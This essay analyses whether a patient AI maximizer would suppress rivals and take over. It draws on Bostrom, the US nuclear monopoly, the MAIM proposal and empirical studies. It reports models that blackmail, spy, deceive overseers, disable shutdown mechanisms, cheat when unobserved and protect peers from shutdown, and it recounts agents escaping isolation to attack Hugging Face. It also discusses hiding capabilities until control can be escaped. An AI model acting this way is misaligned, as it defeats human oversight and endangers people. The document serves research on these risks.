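The Spanish conquests in the Americas may be a precedent for a small group defeating a much larger one. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men of their own. Others in the discussion objected that the Spanish brought diseases their opponents had no immunity to, and that many local rebels joined them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have local allies too. It might secretly manipulate a war between human factions, or advise one of them, and end up in charge.

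Kokotajlo also argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden jump, but he later added a note that the original argument contained "a big mistake".

Experts still disagree along similar lines. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts their views into three groups. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to take over AI research, after which even a small lead will grow until it is insurmountable. The leader can eventually stop every other AI program by threat or by force. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace but expect people to lose control of the AI that wins. The third group expects AI to replace human workers without letting any one actor prevail over the others.

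### How large are the leads now?

The research organization Epoch AI combines measures of AI ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that the next-longest lead was just over three months. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

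Rivals aren't far behind the leading AI models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

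The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Those capabilities might matter more than general ability to an AI that wanted to disable other projects. *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, on which AI scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

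Even these figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to the four-month figure, the true gap would be closer to eight months. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything a company keeps private.

All these gaps are within the range that Bostrom found for the twentieth century. A four-month lead wouldn't let anyone dominate the world at the recent pace of progress, but it would be enormous if AI ability began to double every week. So today's close competition is good evidence that no developer has a decisive advantage now, but much weaker evidence that none will get one during a takeoff.

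### A company's lead is not an AI's lead

A company could be far ahead of its competitors without its AI being able to act against rivals. Katja Grace notes that all the copies of an AI together could be more capable than the rest of humanity and still not act as one strategic unit. A developer might sell versions to many organizations, each of which would adapt its copies to its own goals. The AI would then in some sense have taken over the world, but its copies would be working for much of society.

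Even if every copy had the same goal, the AI would have to persuade its developers to help or act against them. They control its computers and can shut it down or retrain it. A government might also take over the project. The AI would have to escape that control before the company's lead ended in order to exploit the lead.

The AI may also have less time than the company, since its developers' next model could be a rival. The median of seven weeks at the top measures how long individual models lead, so it is the more relevant figure for an AI that fears replacement. A company could stay ahead for ten years even if none of its models led for more than a few months.

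Models from competing companies might have compatible goals, or might merge as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*. Which company was ahead, and by how much, would then matter very little. A close race between companies shows that several groups can build powerful AI, but it doesn't show how many separate agents would be competing for control.

### Why people might hold back

Bostrom names several reasons why a human organization with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton, and he thinks each could be weaker for an AI.

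People usually value extra resources less the more they have. Most wouldn't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state wouldn't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. People also aren't always trying to maximize something. They may stop when an outcome is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think someone in their role should.

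People also hesitate to do something drastic that they can't undo because they're unsure how it will turn out. Even revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to produce what their leaders promised. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might see more clearly what would happen.

Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, 35 of the 60 might later exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 might exclude the other 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has some reason to uphold the existing rules. A superintelligence wouldn't free its human owners from this danger. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overthrows the government that built it, perhaps through a backdoor that an engineer hid in the system.

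Bostrom says an AI that is a single unified agent wouldn't have this problem. That is a demanding condition, given Palladium's doubts about whether a large agent can stay unified.

Finally, seizing control could require terrible acts, though Bostrom thinks this would deter a leader less as its technology improved. If one country could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone or damaging anything, a first strike would be much more tempting. He suggests that if the leader used its advantage to set up a fair and representative world government, there might be no convincing moral objection.

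These comparisons show only that an AI could lack human reasons for restraint. Developers could try to build an AI that values additional resources less as it gains more, or one that refuses to seize power whatever the benefits. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a maximizer with an unlimited desire for resources, which is also the kind of agent considered in the argument about patience.

### A sure tenth or a gamble for everything

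Suppose an AI can either have 10% of all resources for certain or try to take everything, with a 30% chance of success. If it fails, it gets nothing. The table shows how three agents would value these options, where having everything is worth 1.

| How the agent values a share | Value of a sure 10% | Value of the gamble | Lowest chance of success it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10% |
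| By its square root | 0.32 | 0.30 | 32% |
| By its size to the power 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 63% |

The first agent is risk-neutral, so it gambles. The second narrowly prefers the sure share. The third already gets 63% of the maximum value from a tenth of the resources, so it would need much better odds to risk losing that.

None of this depends on patience. If developers could limit how much an AI wants, it might turn down a gamble that a risk-neutral AI would accept, even if both were perfectly patient.

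But this protection depends on the 10% being safe. Suppose the third agent has a 1% chance each year of losing its share to a rival, and accidents add a 0.01% yearly risk that would remain even if it won. By the earlier formula, keeping the share is worth 0.63/0.0101, or about 62, while the gamble is worth 0.3/0.0001, or 3,000. The agent would now gamble unless the yearly risk from the rival were below about 0.011%. With a 5% discount rate, it would keep its 10% even with the 1% risk.

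The third agent gains little from a larger share of resources in any one year, but it values each additional year with the same share as much as the one before. To make a patient agent cautious in this example, its developers would have to limit how much it values extra years as well as extra resources.

Even an agent that already has everything it wants might suppress a rival if it could do so safely. Suppose it owns the one galaxy it needs, but there is a 1% chance that a rival will eventually take it. If suppressing the rival carried a 0.1% chance of losing the galaxy and otherwise removed the danger, acting would make the loss ten times less likely. The agent would leave the rival alone only if acting was more dangerous than coexistence, or if it cared about something besides its own security.

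Modest goals therefore do more to prevent a risky war than to prevent the quiet suppression of a weak project. They also make a deal easier, as Shulman suggested, but the deal would have to secure the agent's galaxy, because offering it a second galaxy would not remove its reason for acting.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union developed its own in 1949. Bostrom thinks that during those years, and for some time afterwards, it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear program, carrying out the threat if necessary.

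Some prominent intellectuals wanted the United States to do something like this, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long been active against war, and the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory. The fear that a rival would catch up is the same fear that drives preventive war in theory. The United States never launched the attack.

In 1946, the United States tried to end the competition over nuclear weapons by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given up its monopoly, and an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power caught breaking the agreement could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members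 could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. An arms race followed, as many people had predicted.

The plan would have created something close to a singleton in one area of policy, and it failed partly because of disagreement over who would control it. Removing the veto would have made enforcement credible, but Stalin expected it to hand power to a hostile majority. Two AIs negotiating a joint successor would have the same difficulty if one of them expected to have little influence over it.

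Bostrom's later example shows that even a generous offer may fail. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences the United States hoped to develop. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom concludes that countries may need a close and trusting relationship before they can cooperate on technology this important. AIs that could verify each other's code might need less trust, but only if they believed the verification.

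It isn't clear that the United States could have won. One participant in *Superintelligence 7* thought it might have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few cities might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. A third doubted that the United States could have kept control after winning. These are guesses, but they show that a monopoly on the most powerful weapon is not necessarily a decisive advantage.

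The leader may not recognize its advantage either. According to Bostrom, Franklin Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, both remained sceptical that the atomic bomb would work or matter much, even after the project to build it had reached full size. An AI might judge its own position better, but it might be unable to test its plan without revealing it.

The relevance of this case to AI depends on why the United States held back. If it held back because it might have lost, an AI with an uncertain advantage would do the same. If it wanted to avoid immense human suffering, an AI with no concern for people would lack that restraint. Bostrom stresses the moral, economic, political and human costs, which he calls "almost unthinkably large" even during the monopoly. One participant in the reading group added risk aversion as a reason. A government offered an even chance of dominating the world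 or being destroyed would probably refuse, while an AI that always wants more might accept.

The long peace that followed is weaker evidence for restraint than it may seem. The two countries have avoided a nuclear war for the 77 years since 1949, but they would have had a 46% chance of doing so even if the risk had been 1% every year. A human government might reasonably be satisfied with that record. A patient maximizer would want to know whether the yearly risk was 1% or a thousandth of that, and 77 years are too few to show which.

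An AI today would also face countries that already have nuclear weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* considers whether AI could help a state destroy a rival's weapons before the rival could use them. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers. But the attacker couldn't test its methods on a real nuclear network without risking an accidental war, and some states have systems designed to retaliate even if their command networks fail. A first strike that was 95% effective would still be a massive gamble, because a country with 300 warheads, for example, would have 15 left.

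Those 15 warheads might deter an AI less than a human government, which cares about its cities. A patient maximizer might care only about whether the attack would permanently end its control. If it could rebuild from backups in a century, the delay would hardly matter. But the threat would work if the AI depended on a few vulnerable data centres, or if other agents could seize control while it was rebuilding.

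### What others might do to stop it

Governments may act before any AI has a decisive advantage. Bostrom expects them to try to nationalize any project on their own territory that seems close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also steal or buy a foreign project, or destroy one it couldn't acquire. Governments would have to notice the project in time to do any of this. The largest projects are fairly easy to watch, but developers could disguise a small one as ordinary software development.

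*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between countries to build superintelligence would raise the risk of a war between great powers. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But if both are true, a state that sees a rival about to succeed has a strong reason to stop it. The paper adds that the winner might lose control of its AI, and that the race would undermine liberal democracy.

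They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Suppose, for example, that each country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

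The argument applies poorly to a patient maximizer that expects to control whatever it builds. Such an agent could gain more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. It would still be a trust dilemma if the agent feared that its successor might not share its goal.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect rivals who fear losing the race to sabotage the attempt. They propose using this threat to keep the peace, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

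The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, separates two claims in the proposal. The first is that a crude version of MAIM already exists by default, because training a superintelligence would require large, obvious facilities that any one rival could attack by hacking, sabotage or, in the extreme, missiles. The second is that governments should deliberately make the arrangement more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects are acceptable, and letting AI systems help with inspections.

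Mowshowitz doubts that the arrangement exists by default, because every major power would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that others did too, and expect them to act. Attacks to stop a rival from getting a dangerous technology are historically rare, even when they would have made strategic sense. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is harder to recognize than a bomb, so a government could easily tell itself that a rival wasn't really building it.

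He also questions how much sabotage would achieve. It might delay a project by only a few months, and it could become less effective once AIs were doing more of the work and checking for errors. States might also hide or protect their data centres. One of his readers added that some major advances have come from better prompting and from further training of existing models, which need less conspicuous facilities than training new models from scratch. Mowshowitz still thinks having the option of such a plan is important.

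A human government in a race might fear a six-month delay more than almost anything, but a patient maximizer could easily tolerate one. Sabotage would matter to it only if a rival could overtake it during the delay, or if the attack would lead people to discover its plans and shut it down permanently.

The threat could also make the AI harder to detect. If it expected people to attack any system that seemed close to a decisive advantage, it would have reason to hide how capable it was until they could no longer stop it, as in the covert phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario. But hiding would mean waiting, and an AI with only a few months' lead might have to choose between acting before it was ready and letting another AI overtake it.

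## Do present AI systems value the far future or act against rivals?

Nobody has yet shown that an existing AI system both gives the far future full weight and tries to stop its rivals. Most published tests look at only one of the two. Language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) usually discount the future when researchers ask them to choose between money now and money later, and many do so inconsistently. Models placed alongside other AIs sometimes cooperate, sometimes threaten nuclear war and sometimes protect one another from shutdown.

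### Why a training discount is not a preference

When developers train an AI with rewards, they choose a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count during training. The finished system doesn't have to discount the future at the same rate, so an AI trained on immediate rewards may still be willing to wait for later ones.

An AI can be more or less patient than the discount factor used in its training would imply. If developers train an AI on one-hour tasks with a discount factor of 1, results in the last minute count as much as results in the first, but nothing in the training rewards the AI for caring about what happens after the hour. Another AI might be trained with a steep discount and still care about the next century because it picked up that concern from human writing. Language models also first learn by predicting text, a stage with no delayed rewards to discount. Researchers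 therefore have to test the model itself to find out how patient it is.

### Money now or money later

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model values money a year away half as much as money now.

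The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which money t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) and k measures impatience. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas ordinary discounting reduces the weight by the same percentage every year. People also tend to discount hyperbolically. The curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the larger models place considerable weight on future value.

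If a model really had such a preference, it would resemble a patient maximizer in that its weights for all future years would add up to infinity, because the curve falls so slowly. But its preferences would change as the rewards got closer. With k = 1, it would prefer 150 units in 11 years to 100 in ten. Ten years later, it would take the 100 immediately rather than wait another year for the 150. An agent like that might plan a long campaign against its rivals and then abandon it for a quick gain. The data stop at five years, though, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

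Two studies disagree about whether models are more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays of up to 50 years, and found that every model discounted future rewards more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite with a standard questionnaire. The models' discount rates (k) were three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't necessarily show that AI has become more patient.

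Even the lower values of k are far from zero. If k is a daily figure, as is usual for this questionnaire, a person would value $100 received in a year at about $17, and the models would value it at between $39 and $63. The models' discount rate for the first year would then be roughly 60% to 160%. In the earlier calculations, a rate of only 1% was enough to remove most of an agent's motive for a long wait.

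### Are these answers preferences at all?

A single value of k can also hide incoherent answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the length of the delay and the bonus for waiting. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the bonus grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most models didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before they answer.

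Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a more basic failure. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In some versions, only results within the next one to five years mattered, so the ten-year payment would arrive too late to help. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still picked it about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. The only models that chose correctly at least 95% of the time were leading commercial models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and some smaller Claude models. The smaller Claude models apparently followed a simple rule that broke down at longer horizons.

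A model may also just be imitating people. In an exchange from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), someone asked a model how it had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and slightly smaller amounts sooner. The model said that it had no preferences of its own and no use for money, and that it had recognized a classic experiment and estimated when a typical person would switch from one option to the other. A model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong, but this one would account for the humanlike curve in GPT-4o's answers.

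*EconEvals* (2025) partly addresses this problem by pairing a model's patience score with two others, one for competence at a similar task with a single clear objective and one for consistency. Researchers can then tell whether a low patience score might come from bad arithmetic or random answers.

Money is also a poor stand-in for an agent's final goal. An agent with no impatience that could earn 5% a year on its savings would want at least $1,276 in five years in place of $1,000 today, so it would appear to discount the future at 5% a year. A better test would use something the model values for its own sake and could neither invest nor lose while waiting. It would also cover centuries, since the argument about singletons concerns far longer periods than five years.

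The evidence that models maximize anything is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how highly each model rated various outcomes, then asked it open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire. The largest models named their own top-rated outcome a little over 60% of the time. Smaller models did so less often, so the trend is towards maximizing, but even the largest models are still far from an idealized maximizer, which would name its top-rated outcome every time.

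### Games with a chance of another round

Repeated games can test how a longer future affects the way players treat opponents. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which 24 players met in pairs. Some players were language models, and the rest followed well-known fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. After each of five phases, the more successful kinds of player gained copies and the less successful lost them. The researchers told each language model the chance that the match would end after any given round, and told it to get as many points as it could.

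The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example of two AIs that can raid each other, where peace could last if the discount factor was at least 0.5. A 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the game ends after each round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, so players who want the most points can sustain cooperation at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

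| Chance that the match ends after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

A longer expected future made the Gemini model much more cooperative, as the folk theorem allows. The OpenAI model hardly responded, and it cooperated most when the expected future was shortest. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, other players exploited it so badly that no copies remained by the third phase. Two older models showed the same difference. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, an earlier Gemini model's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while an earlier OpenAI model's stayed close to 81%.

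Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, with small models that are now well out of date. The mix of opponents also changed as the tournaments went on, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the longer future. Gemini's drop from 77% to 2% is too large to dismiss easily, but the smaller differences could be chance.

Models also cooperated more when most of their opponents were other models. In a separate tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, the Gemini model cooperated 93% of the time, and the OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each cooperated about 96% of the time. The models posed no lasting threat to one another, because none could win permanent control during a match and a victim could retaliate in any later round.

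### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put models in a setting closer to a struggle for survival. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The models saw the possible actions only as descriptions, but Payne scored each action on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 meant threatening a strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

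Of the 21 games, 12 had a stated deadline and nine were open-ended. The highest escalation level that GPT-5.2 reached had a median of 175 in open-ended games, well below the use of any nuclear weapon, and 900 in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all its open-ended games and won 75% of those with a deadline. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions, and Gemini's behaviour varied widely.

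So one model showed more restraint when the future was more open, while another behaved much the same. The cause of GPT-5.2's restraint isn't certain, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a government's survival, so the story changed along with the time limit. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out war, but both times the simulation's random accidents had made its chosen action more extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

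In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If AIs behaved like this in real negotiations, they would have trouble reaching agreements that might avert a war. But a model playing a Cold War leader may be imitating the many books and films in which such leaders refuse to back down.

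The results seem to conflict with the human experiment in which students fought more when they expected a longer future. This is probably because a winning student kept the prize for every later round. In Payne's crises, a decisive victory ended the game, so the winner had no later rounds to benefit from. Neither AI study created the conditions under which patience should favour war.

GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline does resemble another part of the argument, in which an AI has to act before a rival becomes too strong. A losing player near the deadline has little to gain from restraint, because defeat is about to become final. Even an impatient agent would take risks in that position, so the behaviour is little evidence about whether GPT-5.2 is patient.

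### When a model faces replacement

An AI's next version can be a rival, so how a model reacts to being replaced matters here. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models acted as company agents with considerable freedom and faced obstacles to their goals. Models from every major developer tested were willing, at least sometimes, to do serious harm. Some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to someone's death. Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

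Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* classes blackmail and espionage as responses to threats of replacement. Both are directed at the company and its staff. They might stop a replacement, but they don't show that the model is opposed to another AI existing. A model trying only to finish its task could behave the same way.

Whether a model schemes to avoid shutdown seems to depend heavily on how its task is worded. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports a Google DeepMind study of earlier experiments in which models had schemed this way. Many of the prompts had stressed the importance of achieving the goal, and without such language the scheming almost disappeared. An agent with a lasting goal of its own wouldn't need that emphasis, so this is evidence that the models in those experiments had no such goal.

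Mazeika and colleagues studied models' stated preferences. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to futures in which their values had changed, which fits Bostrom's claim that an agent has reason to preserve its goals. But larger models tended to rate outcomes lower if an AI gained power by force, although there were exceptions. Taken at face value, these ratings are some evidence against a disposition to suppress rivals by violence. Mazeika and colleagues caution that a model that prefers to keep its current values wouldn't necessarily act to resist a change.

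### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that AI models often protect other AIs from being shut down, whereas an agent that wanted no rivals should welcome a rival's shutdown. They gave a model a routine job, such as grading another AI's work or managing its files, in which following instructions would lead to the other AI's shutdown. All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misled people or interfered with the shutdown to protect the other AI, though nobody had told them to prevent it.

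According to Kahn, in one scenario Gemini 3 Flash intervened in 99.7% of trials to protect an AI it had worked well with from shutdown. Models also protected uncooperative AIs, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly that the shutdown was unethical. Some other models cheated when grading, but only when they didn't believe people were watching.

This is evidence against suppression because the models could have let another AI be shut down just by following instructions, but they broke the rules to keep it running. They protected even AIs that had treated them badly, which is especially hard to reconcile with the view that AIs distrust one another by default.

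But the other AI was a colleague with no prospect of taking control of anything. A patient maximizer might also protect a weak AI it could use as an ally against people. The presence of another AI also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another AI, compared with 1% when it didn't. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why the models behaved this way. Role-play, imitation of stories in the training data and an overly broad idea of harm could all explain it.

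*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, covered five of the original study's models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. Models again mostly did more for AIs that had cooperated with them, but the size of the effect wasn't reliable. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points.

The replication also replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models tested, people got about as much protection as AIs did. The behaviour therefore looks more like a general reluctance to cause a colleague's removal than loyalty to other AIs. This reluctance may be a side effect of training models to be kind.

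Such reluctance might restrain a future AI from suppressing rivals, but it might not last as AI improves. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected others less than smaller ones did, though the decline wasn't steady.

### Hundreds of agents working together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how the agents treated one another. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

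The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents risked failing their own assignments so that the group could learn something, often because other agents urged them to. The agents doing the urging looked for those with little of their budget left, so the sacrifice was often small. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and impersonation became enough of a problem that the agents developed a way to authenticate their messages.

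This was large-scale cooperation that nobody had asked for, but it is a poor test of rivalry. The agents were copies of a few models from one developer, with very similar training. Many had the same problem, and one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Copies that want the same thing are more like parts of a single agent than rivals.

The incident is more relevant to whether copies of an AI could act as one strategic unit. Katja Grace doubted that they necessarily would. These agents did so, imperfectly, for a few days. To learn about rivalry, researchers would need to see how such a group treated a capable outsider with incompatible goals.

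### An experiment that would test the argument

Role-play can show that some prompt will get a model to blackmail, deceive or escalate, but not that the model has a lasting goal, because the goal usually comes from the prompt and disappears when the session ends. Games show whether a model responds to explicit incentives. Real incidents show behaviour that nobody asked for, but no one can rerun them with more patient agents to see what changes.

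For the same reason, the lack of suppression so far isn't strong evidence that future AIs would be safe to live alongside. None of these models had a realistic chance of gaining lasting control. Some of them also behaved better when they thought someone was watching, and a more capable agent could do this more consistently.

A direct test would need a rival that could permanently end the agent's pursuit of its goal, and defeating that rival would have to bring lasting safety. Suppose a player earns one point for every round it stays in control, and a rival has a 1% chance each round of eliminating it for good. The player can reduce this chance to 0.01%, but only by first giving up its points for some number of rounds, during which the 1% risk continues. The table shows the maximum number of rounds a player would give up to get the highest expected total.

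| Chance that the game ends each round | Most rounds worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 1% | 33 |
| 0.1% | 208 |

Researchers could compare models' choices with these figures. They could then add defences that need few resources, add enforceable deals, or let the defeated rival return after a few rounds. If the argument is right, models should suppress the rival less in each of these versions.

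This game would test only whether models can follow the reasoning when given the numbers. To test whether patience itself produces suppression, researchers could train several AIs in the same simulated world, where rivals grow over time, and vary only the discount factor. Training with different discount factors doesn't guarantee that the AIs learn different degrees of patience, so researchers would have to check this by giving them new choices. Then they could see whether the more patient AIs suppressed rivals before expanding.

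Steering might be an easier way to test whether patience affects how a model treats rivals. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's choices towards the long or short term by changing its internal activity, and at best multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Stronger changes made its writing worse. If a similar method worked on a more capable model, researchers could make that model more or less patient and watch how it treated a rival. If its patience changed but its treatment of the rival didn't, the argument that patience gives an AI reason to want no rivals might still hold for an idealized maximizer, but it would be a poor guide to that model's behavior.
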